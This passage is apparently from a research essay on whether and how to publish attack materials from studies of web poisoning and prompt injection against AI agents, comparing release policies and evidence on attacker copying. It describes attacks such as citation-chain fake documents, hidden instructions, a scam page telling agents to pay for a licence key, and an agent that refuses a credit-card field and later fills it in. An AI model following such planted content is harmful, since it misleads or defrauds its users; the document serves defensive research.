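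Limiting actions also does little against evidence poisoning. When an agent believes a false safety complaint and recommends the wrong tour company, the user sees an ordinary booking and has no reason to refuse it. Protection then depends on how the agent weighs evidence, which Zendel and colleagues tried to improve with an instruction they published. Attackers can read that instruction too, and might get around it by rewording the same complaint and posting it from several accounts, though the researchers did not test this. Sharing the instruction only with notified companies would have made this harder, but it would have kept the instruction from the small developers whom no embargo would have reached.

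## The case for restricting attack materials

Some researchers do not plan to publish their attack materials even after an embargo ends. When their ninety-day embargo ends, Zendel and colleagues will still share their full set of fake reviews only on request. Supporters of restricted release want this to be normal practice in web-poisoning research. They would publish the finding, the measurements and the defence, but withhold whatever would do most to make misuse easier.

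### Why hold anything back?

The main argument for restricting attack materials is that defenders and attackers need different things. If a study finds that agents trust three webpages that cite each other, a developer can start designing a protection straight away, but an attacker still has to write the three pages, make them convincing and test them. Pan and colleagues reason this way about FORGE, their attack on deep research agents. They disclose the weakness so that people designing defences know what to defend against, but they withhold "the components that would most directly lower the cost of real-world misuse".

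Some valuable findings can be shared without any attack material. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent filling in a job application that ended with a deceptive request for a credit card number. The agent had included a rule against giving out sensitive information in its summary of the task, and at first it refused to fill in the field. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through, and kept trying. Over these attempts it treated the field first as unsafe, then as irrelevant, then as necessary, and finally entered the number. A developer could limit retries based on this account without seeing the page.

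Secrecy can also keep a test useful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models resist jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers withhold the exact prompts partly because a developer could train a model on them, which would raise the model's score without making it harder to attack in other ways. They cite BenchRisk, an assessment that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. Supporters of open release respond to the same problem by publishing attack generators.

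A researcher who withholds attack material can still publish it later, but can't take it back once it is public. Maple and colleagues therefore treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm.

### SearchGEO's release policy

Chen and colleagues recognise that their attack documents and the procedure for making them could help people manipulate agents through search results. They release some materials publicly and others on request, and withhold the rest.

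The public tier contains the code, settings, test questions, attack labels, overall results and cleaned-up model outputs. The paper also includes the full prompts for the judging model, so readers can see what counted as a successful attack. For example, an attack still counted as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's product but told the user to consult a professional.

The on-request tier contains the attack documents, the search results that the agents saw and the raw records of each run. The attack documents fill 264 files and include 528 fake sources. Anyone who wants these materials must agree not to deploy them, use them in experiments on live search rankings or pass them on. The recipient gets a link that expires.

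Chen and colleagues release no instructions for manipulating live rankings, no working malicious programs and no live websites. They also withhold the records of how they edited the documents. A language model wrote the first drafts, and reviewers removed signs that a machine had written them. A list of those signs could help attackers disguise fake pages, but also help developers detect them.

The paper gives an example of each kind of attack. It includes the markup and sample wording for hidden text, but describes the documents used for false consensus and the citation chain in a sentence or two. This difference in detail suits the results of the main test, in which the attacks easiest to copy from the paper were among the least successful.

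The policy is inconsistent only about raw copyrighted search results. Chen and colleagues list these in their ethics statement among the things they don't release, but in an appendix they offer them on request. The results are ordinary webpages, so releasing them poses little security risk. But anyone repeating the experiment would need them, because the agents weighed the fake pages against real ones.

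### FORGE's experiment

FORGE (July 2026) uses sets of five documents, each of which argues step by step from an uncontroversial starting point to a false claim. Later documents cite the earlier ones, so an agent seems to have found several lines of research that reach the same conclusion.

Pan and colleagues wrote one set for each of 25 questions on five kinds of topic. They mainly tested gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, running on OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. In the web version of the test, the number of search results was fixed, so a planted document reached the agent only if it displaced a real one.

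A report can repeat a false claim in passing or build its whole argument on one, so a yes-or-no measure of success would miss a lot. Pan and colleagues instead took 30 claims from each report, and had a language model sort them by type and mark those that matched the planted story. They then calculated a score called PRISM:

PRISM = total weight of the matching claims ÷ total weight of all the claims

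A factual claim has a weight of 4, and a claim that frames how readers see the whole topic has a weight of 8. Suppose a report contains two factual claims (4 each), one claim about causes (7) and one framing claim (8), for a total weight of 23. If only the framing claim matches the planted story, the score is 8 ÷ 23, or 34.8 per cent, although that is only one claim in four. The researchers chose the weights themselves and haven't tested them on readers. Other weightings changed the scores but not the overall pattern.

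With five documents planted, the average score was 26.4 per cent. By question type, the average ranged from 14.2 per cent for questions that required the agent to compare methods to 35.1 per cent for questions about future trends. Pan and colleagues say readers should treat these figures as an upper bound, because their simulated search did not account for site reputation, the age of pages or spam filters.

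With three documents planted, the score stayed between about 13 and 16 per cent as the agent did more rounds of research, but the damage became harder to see. The planted story mostly appeared as a slant on the topic after one round, while more of it was stated as plain fact after several.

### A defence that needs no attack material

FORGE works mainly by changing what the agent decides to look up next. A defence called Root Query Anchoring therefore shows the agent the user's original question again whenever it plans new sub-questions. On ten of the 25 questions, this reduced the average score from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent. The three other defences that Pan and colleagues tried left it between 23.9 and 29.3 per cent. Root Query Anchoring also raised the reports' quality score from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because they stayed closer to the question.

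The defence also helped two other open-source agents. The average score fell from 7.5 to 4.0 per cent on Perplexica and from 15.9 to 6.6 per cent on DeerFlow. Results varied so much between questions that these averages are only rough.

Wu and colleagues found that a similar reminder helped browser agents. Giving one agent's planner the user's original instruction raised the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage from 19.35 to 43.59 per cent. Removing a reminder of the user's goal from another agent lowered that share from 70.73 to 54.05 per cent.

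These results are good evidence for restricted release. Two groups studying different attacks on different agents arrived at much the same protection, and a developer can add it from a one-sentence description, without needing a poisoned document. Testing how well it works in a particular product may still require one.

### Does FORGE's release match its policy?

Pan and colleagues say they don't release optimised document sets, scripts that build the documents automatically or tools for getting them into live search results. They say their appendix contains only "abstracted prompt templates".

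The appendix contains the prompts in the order the researchers used them, complete except for blanks for the topic and the false claim. The prompts cover making the argument, getting the documents retrieved and avoiding one kind of automatic filter. The appendix also lists the model that wrote the documents, its settings and the checklist that human reviewers used.

In the README, Pan and colleagues describe their public repository as the code release for the attack and its evaluation. They list the same templates, the scoring program, the defence, a copy of gpt-researcher and helper code for organising the chain of claims. The attack files they describe do not include finished documents or a script that runs every step, so the release seems to comply with the policy as written.

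The policy may not withhold the right things. The finished documents support false claims about 25 particular questions, and few attackers will care about any of them. The templates can produce documents on any topic. The researchers' own tests also suggest that step-by-step arguments and links between documents strengthen the attack, and the published prompts include instructions for both. On the ten-question subset, five varied documents with neither feature scored 20.6 per cent. Adding a step-by-step argument to each document raised the score to 27.9 per cent, and linking the documents raised it to 38.5 per cent.

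If a capable attacker could have written similar prompts anyway, that is a reason to publish everything, not a reason to keep the documents private while publishing the instructions for writing them. SearchGEO is more consistent on this point because it describes what Chen and colleagues asked the language model to do when it wrote their documents, but doesn't include the prompt.

### What counts as "exploit-ready"?

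In *Harness Matters* (November 2026), Wu and colleagues studied the harness, the software that connects a model to a browser. They ran agents through 505 tasks in a framework called WebTrap Farm. A webpage contained planted instructions in 158 tasks and had a deceptive design in 187, and the user made a harmful request in the other 160. The attacks succeeded 32.55 per cent of the time against open-source agents. The researchers paired each attack with an ordinary version of the same task to distinguish agents that resisted the attack from those that failed to use the page.

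According to its ethics statement, the WebTrap Farm paper does not release "exploit-ready procedures", attack configurations for real websites, or anything that directly enables attacks on deployed agents. It also links to a public repository for WebTrap Farm. The conference committee that accepted the paper praised the framework as a tool for future research, and other researchers would need attack pages to use it.

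The policy and the tool are compatible only if attack pages made for a private test site don't count as exploit-ready. That's reasonable here, because Wu and colleagues used only methods and wording that at least two earlier studies had tested, so an attacker would learn little from the pages. But the ethics statement doesn't define "exploit-ready", so another researcher couldn't use it to decide whether to publish a particular page.

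### Criteria from a jailbreak benchmark

In an October 2026 paper from MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, Maple and colleagues gave eight open models a set of harmful requests, first as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent.

The benchmark doesn't cover agents, but its advice on release is general enough to apply to them. Researchers should ask whether a piece of information only documents a weakness, or whether it greatly reduces the effort, skill or resources that someone needs to exploit it. Four of the criteria that Maple and colleagues list are especially useful for web poisoning:

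- severity, or how much harm the attack could do
- transferability, or whether it works on other models and products
- scalability, or how cheaply an attacker can repeat it against many targets
- patchability, or whether anyone can fix the weakness

Two of SearchGEO's attacks, the hidden order and the citation chain, show how this works in practice.

| Criterion | Hidden order | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|
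| Severity | A bad recommendation, or stolen data if the agent can read private accounts and send messages | A bad recommendation, or a malicious add-on if the user or agent installs one |
| Transferability | Succeeded once on each of two models out of 13 | Succeeded at least once on 12 models out of 13 |
| Scalability | The same wording can go on any number of pages | Each new claim needs three new documents |
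| Patchability | Ordinary program code can remove hidden text | A defensive prompt still left success rates of 25.0 to 68.2 per cent on three models |

Transferability and patchability favor publishing the hidden order and withholding the citation chain. Scalability favors the opposite, and so does severity if the researcher considers the worst realistic case, since a hidden order could make an agent leak someone's email. Maple and colleagues don't say how to weigh the criteria, so two careful researchers could use them and reach different decisions.

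The ratings also depend on the attacker's goal. In SearchGEO's smaller test with fake add-ons, hidden text worked on GPT-5.4-mini in all four scenarios, although neither version of hidden text had worked on that model in the main test. A researcher who had run only the main test would have thought that hidden text was almost harmless to users of GPT-5.4-mini.

Printing the hidden markup probably did little harm. Greshake and colleagues had already described a hidden-text attack in 2023, so a new example saves an attacker very little work. A tested set of citation-chain documents would save more work, because writing three convincing documents takes effort and no filter removes them.

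Patchability is the hardest criterion to apply. If nobody can fix a weakness, a published attack stays dangerous for longer, which is a reason to withhold it. But users of the affected products can then protect themselves only if they know about the problem, so there is also a reason to publish. Restricted release is a sensible answer, since researchers can tell the public that agents trust documents that cite each other without releasing a set of such documents.

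### Where each study draws the line

The table compares the four release policies. "Withheld" means that the researchers don't offer the item even on request.

| Study | Published | On request | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Code, questions, labels, cleaned-up outputs, overall results, judging prompts | Attack documents, search results shown to agents, raw records | Instructions for manipulating live rankings, malicious programs, live sites, editing records |
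| Pan and colleagues | Evaluation code, overall results, defence, prompt templates | Nothing offered | Document sets, automatic construction scripts, tools for live placement |
| Wu and colleagues | Test framework, attack categories, results, design advice | Nothing offered | "Exploit-ready" procedures, configurations for real sites |
| Maple and colleagues | Overall grades, combined results, scoring rules, error rates | Attack prompts and code, model responses and detailed results, for authorised reviewers | Nothing listed |

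Researchers in neighbouring fields place similar restrictions on attack materials. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build practice networks for testing AI hacking agents. They keep their guides to each attack separate from the rest of the test and share them only for research.

Researchers can also withhold results. Maple and colleagues don't publish how each model did on each type of harm, partly because these figures could show attackers which model is weakest. They also think such sensitive results should have a reliable margin of error, which they can't yet provide because their automatic judge makes too many mistakes. They expect to publish some of the figures later. Child-safety experts told them that results for individual models would help organisations that deal with child sexual exploitation.

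### Results that outsiders cannot check

The most obvious drawback of restricted release is that other people have to take some results on trust. The amount depends on what the researchers withhold.

Anyone can recalculate SearchGEO's success rates from the judging model's verdicts in the public files. Checking whether those verdicts were right is harder because, according to Chen and colleagues, the cleaned-up outputs keep only identifiers, attack labels and the judging model's structured answers. A researcher has to request the private files to reread what an agent told its user or to run the same test on a new model.

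A researcher could instead write new attack documents and see whether the finding holds. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample of the attack content and tried it on GPT-5.4-mini, and at most one result in 308 changed. But GPT-5.4-mini had already resisted almost every original attack. The test shows that changing the writer didn't make that model vulnerable, but it gives little information about models like Gemini 3 Flash, on which the original documents often worked.

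FORGE's figures are harder to check. The scoring program marks a claim as affected when it matches a claim in the planted documents, so nobody can recalculate the 26.4 per cent, or the defence's improvement from 38.5 to 18.3 per cent, without those documents. Restricted release is supposed to give the public a defence they can rely on, but the public can't confirm that this one works without the withheld material.

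Other researchers can use the templates to write their own documents, but a different score would be hard to interpret because the new documents might be weaker or the original researchers might have made a mistake. The score also depends on the judge. When Pan and colleagues had seven models score the same ten runs, the averages ranged from 23.8 to 28.2 per cent.

They also tested Root Query Anchoring only against documents written without it in mind. They acknowledge that an attacker could adapt by matching the documents more closely to the user's original question. The 18.3 per cent figure may therefore be too optimistic. Checking it would require someone to build the stronger attack that the policy is meant to keep out of circulation.

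Maple and colleagues suggest ways for outsiders to check results without a public release, such as confidential appendices, secure stores of evidence and third-party verification. A team that holds a private set of attacks could also run it on other people's agents and return only the scores. The company with the shopping assistant could then learn how its product handles the citation chain without receiving the documents. Somebody would have to pay for this, and the company would have to let another organisation test its product. The company would also learn less than it would from the attacks themselves, because its developers couldn't tell from an overall score which sentence misled the agent.

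### Who gets access

On-request access works only if the right people can get it. Chen and colleagues state what recipients may do with the files, but not who qualifies or how quickly they will answer requests. A student without a well-known supervisor can't tell from these terms whether it's worth asking.

Maple and colleagues offer their evidence to authorised auditors and trusted researchers, but give no test for who counts as trusted. So far, an MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Maple and colleagues include people from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, all of which develop models. Dziemian and colleagues likewise restricted access, sharing their full set of attacks only with government institutes.

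Such access restrictions tend to favour organisations that have the resources to write their own attacks. A small company that builds one agent would benefit most from a ready-made test, but is less likely to know the people who control access to it. Pan and colleagues avoid this unfairness by not sharing their documents at all, but this means no one else can check the results.

Access may also get worse over time if the person who answers requests changes jobs or files on a university account disappear. Nobody seems to have measured how often researchers in this field supply materials they promised on request. Without such a study, "available on request" is a statement of intent, not evidence that other people can get the files.

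Researchers could reduce these problems by storing the files with an institution that will outlast the project. They could publish the rules for access and a deadline for answering applicants. They could also report how many requests they receive, grant and refuse, which would show whether outsiders ever get access.

### What an agreement can enforce

An agreement not to deploy attack documents is hard to enforce. If a recipient posted one of SearchGEO's fake reviews under an invented name, Chen and colleagues might never find out. If they did, they would have to work out which recipient was responsible. The expiring link limits when people can download the files, but it doesn't affect copies they have already saved.

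Researchers could make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the documents. This would work best against someone who copied them exactly. A language model can reword a document such as a review in seconds, and the new version might be just as persuasive.

The agreement is more useful against carelessness. Without a clear rule against passing the files on, a researcher who wants to follow good practice might upload the whole set to a public repository, where other people could copy it and AI agents could read it. Because of the rule, the original team also knows who has the files and can warn them if a problem comes up.

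## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Researchers who publish everything tend to assume that attackers could get the material anyway, while those who hold it back assume that publication would spare attackers work that many would never do themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to examine both assumptions by asking how much a publication adds to what attackers and defenders could already do, and whether defenders can act on it.

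### What each side gains

How much a paper helps attackers depends on whether they can understand and use it, and on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by working it out or learning it from each other, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. People who could have invented the attack themselves gain little from the paper, as do people who can't follow it, so publication most helps those in between, in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A new insight mainly helps skilled attackers, while finished code mainly helps unskilled ones, because a skilled reader could have written the code from the description.

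Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same two considerations to defenders and add three more: how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

They reject the common excuse that another group would soon have published the same thing. Every group could reason that way, so researchers should choose the policy they would want their whole field to follow. The framework covers only security, so a paper that makes misuse slightly worse might still be worth publishing for other reasons.

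The balance can be put as a simple inequality. Let *A* be the number of attackers who could use an attack without the publication, and *N* the number who can use it only because of the publication. Let *d* be the fraction by which defenders reduce the attack's success rate as a result of what they read. If all attackers try equally often and do equal harm when they succeed, publication reduces the total harm when

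(*A* + *N*)(1 − *d*) < *A*, or equivalently *d* > *N* / (*A* + *N*)

As an invented example, if 100 attackers could carry out an attack without the paper and publication adds 200, defenders have to reduce the success rate by two thirds to break even. The instruction that Zendel and colleagues published against fake safety complaints reduced success by 95 per cent in their tests. It would meet that threshold if agents that receive at least 71 per cent of the attacks adopted it. SearchGEO's defensive prompt, which reduced the harm on Gemini 3 Flash by 6 to 22 per cent, would not meet it even if everyone used the prompt.

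### Why software's rules may not fit AI

Much of the argument about publishing AI research borrows from computer security. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that partial release was futile. One of them pointed out that security researchers often delay disclosing a software flaw by only about a month.

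Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments work for software because software has unusual advantages. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also so plentiful that attackers will probably find some without help.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are even harder to replace than locks. Criminals once used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Detectors offer only limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively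 conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

In web poisoning, the AI agent is the target rather than the attacker's tool. This helps defenders because, as with other software, the developer can change the agent. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can add an instruction that protects every user at once. But it usually lacks a complete fix, because poisoning can exploit habits the agent needs. Believing several sources that agree is sensible, much like trusting a familiar voice, and an agent that stopped doing it would be worse at research.

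### What attackers are doing now

Any estimate of *A* must start with what people already plant on the web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages, and added results from two search engines that index internet-connected servers. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions across these sources. In Common Crawl, 9,676 pages contained at least one planted instruction, or about one page in 124,000.

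Few of these resemble the thefts and frauds that researchers test. The table shows what the instructions seemed intended to do. Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from using personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
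| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the agent's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Site operators put 78.4 per cent of the instructions on their own sites, and only 1.4 per cent came from comments and other user posts. Many of these people were defending their work against AI companies, so calling them all attackers would be misleading.

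Khodayari and colleagues grouped near-identical messages into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions. To test whether the instructions worked, they had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different ones, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models reading plain text, where hidden text looks like the rest of the page. Rates were lower in two of the other formats partly because the pages were too long for some models to process. An agent with tools and a longer task might be easier or harder to fool than a model that only writes a summary.

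Malicious cases seem to be increasing. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32 per cent more in February 2026 than in November 2025. It published the percentage without the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Some of the promotional text it found seemed to come from automated marketing software.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Mayur Sewani of the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live cases, including an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal and another to delete files. Sewani takes the templates shared across several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people could also have copied them from one site to another. One of the ten cases was a message telling AI systems that the copyright owner had forbidden them to answer, which Khodayari and colleagues would probably have counted as defensive.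 According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a clearer case of fraud. The security firm found a site that posed as documentation for a programming library and told agents to clear an error by buying a $3 licence key. Its operator had ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites and had tried to raise the page's search ranking. SearchGEO's threat model assumes that attackers succeed in raising their pages' rankings.

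In July 2026 Zscaler reported sending an agent to the scam site with each of 26 models. The agent had a payment tool with no spending limit, but no real money was at risk. Four models paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In a second test, the agent had to judge a fake version of a cryptocurrency service. Two models accepted it under some conditions, but none did when the real site was available for comparison. The tests don't show that any real user's agent has paid. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the payment requested on the site, possibly from earlier scams.

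### Did attackers learn this from research?

Researchers have printed wording like this for years, and 54 templates cover nearly all the planted instructions, so it's tempting to conclude that attackers copied the researchers. The data can't show this. Khodayari and colleagues built their list of 3,963 search phrases from research papers, industry reports, blog posts and public demonstrations, then added variations. Google and Sewani also searched for well-known phrases. If 1,000 pages used familiar wording and 9,000 used wording that nobody had catalogued, such a search would return only the 1,000, and all of them would look copied. Khodayari and colleagues accordingly describe their count as a lower bound that may miss disguised, non-English and entirely new instructions. (The GitHub study avoided this bias by looking for hidden text of any kind.)

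Even if an attacker's wording matches a published example, the attacker may not have copied it. Two people who want a model to abandon its task may choose the same obvious words, and researchers also collect examples from attackers.

It's more informative to look for techniques that only researchers are known to have used. Google did not find significant numbers of advanced attacks, such as ones that used the data-theft prompts researchers had published in 2025. It took this as a sign that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale". This is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that the publications had helped few attackers by early 2026. However, the archive leaves out most social media, and it could miss prompts that thieves send by email or show only to AI agents. Google also expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated soon, as attackers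 use agents to automate their work.

Phrase searches can't find evidence poisoning, because a false review contains no telltale command. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* cites industry reporting that firms already tailor their content to influence chatbots' recommendations. Some of this is ordinary marketing and some may be deceptive, and phrase searches can't separate the two. So the real-world use of the attacks that did best in SearchGEO is also the hardest to measure.

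There is better evidence that defenders read attack research, because some of them say they do. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how the company took a published method for making models break content rules and adapted it to test for security failures. Khodayari and colleagues shared the instructions they had collected with model developers, two companies that sell protective filters, and the design company Canva. Neither example includes a measurement of how much safer any agent became, which is the *d* in the inequality.

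### Can attackers rebuild what researchers withhold?

Withholding an attack document achieves little if a language model can write another one. A small commercial model drafted SearchGEO's documents, so the model's safeguards evidently didn't prevent this. Chen and colleagues edited the drafts by hand, partly to ensure that differences in success came from the type of attack and not from quirks in how the documents were made. Someone promoting one product might need only three documents and wouldn't need to control for such quirks.

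Models can also do much of the testing. In *Building an Indirect Prompt Injection Workflow*, Guy (2026) describes using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write, test and refine injections against a system built on two Claude Sonnet models.

In *Agent Hacks Agents* (July 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues went further and automated the discovery of weaknesses. A commercial coding agent proposes an explanation for why another agent might fail and states what evidence would disprove it. The coding agent then designs an attack to test the explanation, and keeps explanations that hold up in repeated tests. The researchers used these explanations to write attacks for new tasks, with one attempt at each. The attacks did better than the benchmarks' published payloads on two of three benchmarks, and about as well on the third.

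Anyone who could run such a system would have gained little from those payloads. They would still need a copy of the target agent to practise on and enough money for a long series of trials. Some of the attacks also didn't involve web content, because the attacker was the agent's own user.

The system reuses explanations of why attacks work, and restricted release usually leaves those explanations public. If a model can turn an explanation into a working attack, restricted release withholds the part that a well-equipped attacker needs least. But withholding the explanations would also hurt defenders. Mao and colleagues used the same explanations to decide where to repair the agents, and on the benchmark where they tried this, the repairs worked better than the strongest general-purpose defence.

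The inequality shows how the decision changes when models are capable. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical people who want to carry out an attack, and all the numbers are invented.

| | Without a capable model | With a capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Can attack with no publication | 100 | 700 |
| Can attack once the finding is public | 300 | 850 |
| Can attack once the payloads are public too | 600 | 900 |
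| Reduction in success needed to justify publishing the finding | 66.7% | 17.6% |
| Further reduction needed to justify adding the payloads | 50.0% | 5.6% |

With capable models, there are far more attackers whatever researchers do, but publication adds fewer, so a much smaller improvement in defences would justify it. Releasing the payloads still has to improve defences more than publishing the finding alone would. Otherwise, it would add 50 attackers without preventing any attacks.

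The calculation treats all attackers as equally effective. But a tested payload might also save a skilled attacker time, or work better than one they wrote themselves. Either effect would raise the reduction needed in the bottom row.

An attacker whose model writes convincing pages still has to get agents to find them. Tools for raising pages in live search rankings might therefore help an attacker more than any set of documents, and SearchGEO and FORGE withhold such tools. Withholding them may not hinder experienced fraudsters, since the operator of the site that Zscaler found was already manipulating search results.

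### What happens after a software exploit comes out?

Software security has much longer records of what attackers do with published flaws, and in those records attackers exploit only a minority of them. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) covers 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018, of which attackers were recorded exploiting 3.7 per cent.

Software flaws that attackers exploit are more likely than others to have public exploit code. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found that 36.4 per cent had a public exploit. It cites an earlier study by Householder and colleagues in which 3,164 of 75,807 flaws (4.2 per cent) had one. The two studies used different records, but that is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The gap doesn't show that publishing the code caused the attacks, because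 serious flaws in popular software attract both researchers and criminals, who may write exploits independently. Nearly two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public exploit on record.

Knowing whether attacks began before or after an exploit was published would help, but the dates are often poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that most recorded exploitation dates are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. One data collector had also recorded the publication of exploits as attacks, an error that accounted for 40 per cent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. Anyone who had used those records to study the effect of publishing exploits would have found that attacks always began immediately after publication.

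Studies of disclosure in general reach different conclusions. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe research by Bilge and Dumitraş on 18 flaws, all of which attackers were using before the public knew about them. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Attackers were responding to news of the flaw, whether or not code had been published.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found no such surge. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited did not change, and the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 per cent before the launch.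 Mosk suggests that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did.

The two results are compatible because Bilge and Dumitraş studied flaws that criminals already knew about, while many of the flaws in Mosk's study were probably new to everyone except the firms that could fix them.

This evidence only partly applies to web poisoning. Attackers may well ignore most published injections, as they do most published software flaws, and Google's scans are consistent with that. But injections are easier to reuse than software exploits, so attackers might use a larger share of them. Mosk's reassuring result comes from firms that kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, but a weakness in an AI agent may have no complete fix.

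### A test using web archives

Researchers could measure copying directly by tracking distinctive phrases through successive web crawls, before and after the phrases appear in print. Google has already done part of this by repeating one scan on several editions of Common Crawl. Khodayari and colleagues did another part by looking up older copies of the pages where they had found planted instructions, and 65.8 per cent of the copies from a year earlier already contained one. They started from pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so they missed instructions that site owners had removed by then. Searching every edition of the archive separately would catch those too.

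Testing whether attackers copy published attacks is simplest when researchers invent the attack. They would include a phrase that nobody else is likely to write and check before publication that it appears nowhere online. If the phrase later appeared on a site that isn't discussing the research, that would suggest copying.

Attacks that researchers find on the web are harder, because their use might have grown anyway. Here the researchers could publish a random half of the rare phrases they find and keep the other half private for a year. The effect of publication is then

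(growth in sites using published phrases) − (growth in sites using private phrases)

If the published half went from 100 sites to 160 and the private half from 100 to 130, publication would account for 30 extra sites. (These numbers are also invented.)

Three details of the counting matter:

- Researchers should count sites, not pages. One template that Khodayari and colleagues found was on 1,463 pages but only two sites.
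- They have to remove quotations. Only 12,075 of the 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl were real planted instructions, and many of the others were in tutorials and articles. A newly published attack would attract exactly this kind of coverage.
- They should divide by the number of sites in each crawl, since the archive's size and coverage change.

Finding no hosts that use a phrase would also be informative. The October 2025 search covered 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly equivalent to sites. If none of them used the phrase, and they were a random sample of the web, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one host in eight million across the web used it.

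Researchers could already start a rough test of whether attackers copy published instructions. Khodayari and colleagues have published the text of the planted instructions they found, but they share the site addresses only with researchers they have vetted. Of their 363 templates, 144 appeared only once, and later crawls could show whether any of these have spread. There is no unpublished set of templates for comparison, but researchers could at least check whether use of the 144 grew faster than use of planted instructions in general.

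The test can measure direct copying, the most obvious risk of publishing finished payloads. It would miss attackers who reword what they read, which is easy with a language model. It would also miss attacks sent by email, attacks on pages shown only to agents, and nearly all evidence poisoning.

A similar comparison could measure what defenders gain. Researchers would write a large set of attacks, publish a random half with an explanation of the weakness, and run both halves on each new model. If the published attacks stopped working sooner than the unpublished ones, developers had probably learned from the examples. If the published attacks failed while the unpublished ones kept working, developers might have trained their models to recognise particular wording and left the weakness in place. If both halves stopped working at the same rate, the examples had probably taught developers little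 beyond the explanation.

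## Experiments on real websites

Most attack studies use simulated sites or saved pages, so they don't show whether the same attacks would work on the live web. Testing that means working closer to sites that other people own and use, where a careless test could mislead a stranger's agent or damage a stranger's business. Researchers can choose how closely their tests involve these sites, and they can often learn what they need without publishing anything false.

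### Six ways to test an attack

The table starts with the method that exposes outsiders least.

| Method | What it can show | Whom it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of real pages | Whether an agent falls for an attack on a realistic page | Almost nobody, although naming the copied site may harm its reputation |
| Pages the researchers host | Whether the attack works on an agent that loads the page over a network | Strangers whose agents find the page, if it is public |
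| Real pages altered only in the researchers' browser | Whether the attack works alongside a site's current content | The site and its users, if the agent orders, posts or deletes something |
| Passive crawling | What people have already planted | Site owners, through extra traffic or unwanted attention |
| Harmless markers on live services | Whether an outsider's text reaches an agent | Users and moderators who come across a meaningless string |
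| Poisoned content published live | Whether agents find the content and believe it | Anyone who receives the false answer |

When researchers alter a real page in their own browser, nobody else sees the change, but the experiment can still affect other people because the agent is connected to the live site. If the planted text makes the agent place an order or post a message, the shop receives a real order or other users see a real message. On an offline copy, the same actions don't reach the shop or its users.

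Researchers can study crawled web pages without planting attacks, but they can find only attacks that already exist, like those Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Zscaler also planted nothing when it visited a live scam site, and it put only its own agents at risk.

Researchers can test the whole attack, from getting a page into the search results to changing an agent's answer, only by publishing the page on the live web. If the attack works, people outside the experiment may also get false answers.

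### What "real websites" meant in two studies

Researchers can truthfully report tests on real websites even if they changed nothing on a live site, so readers have to check where the researchers made their changes.

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) studies a browser agent that fills in forms for its user. The attacker controls part of a website's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a contaminated software library. The attacker adds an invisible field to a form, and the agent types the user's personal details into it. One figure illustrates the attack on "a real website", the games retailer GameStop.

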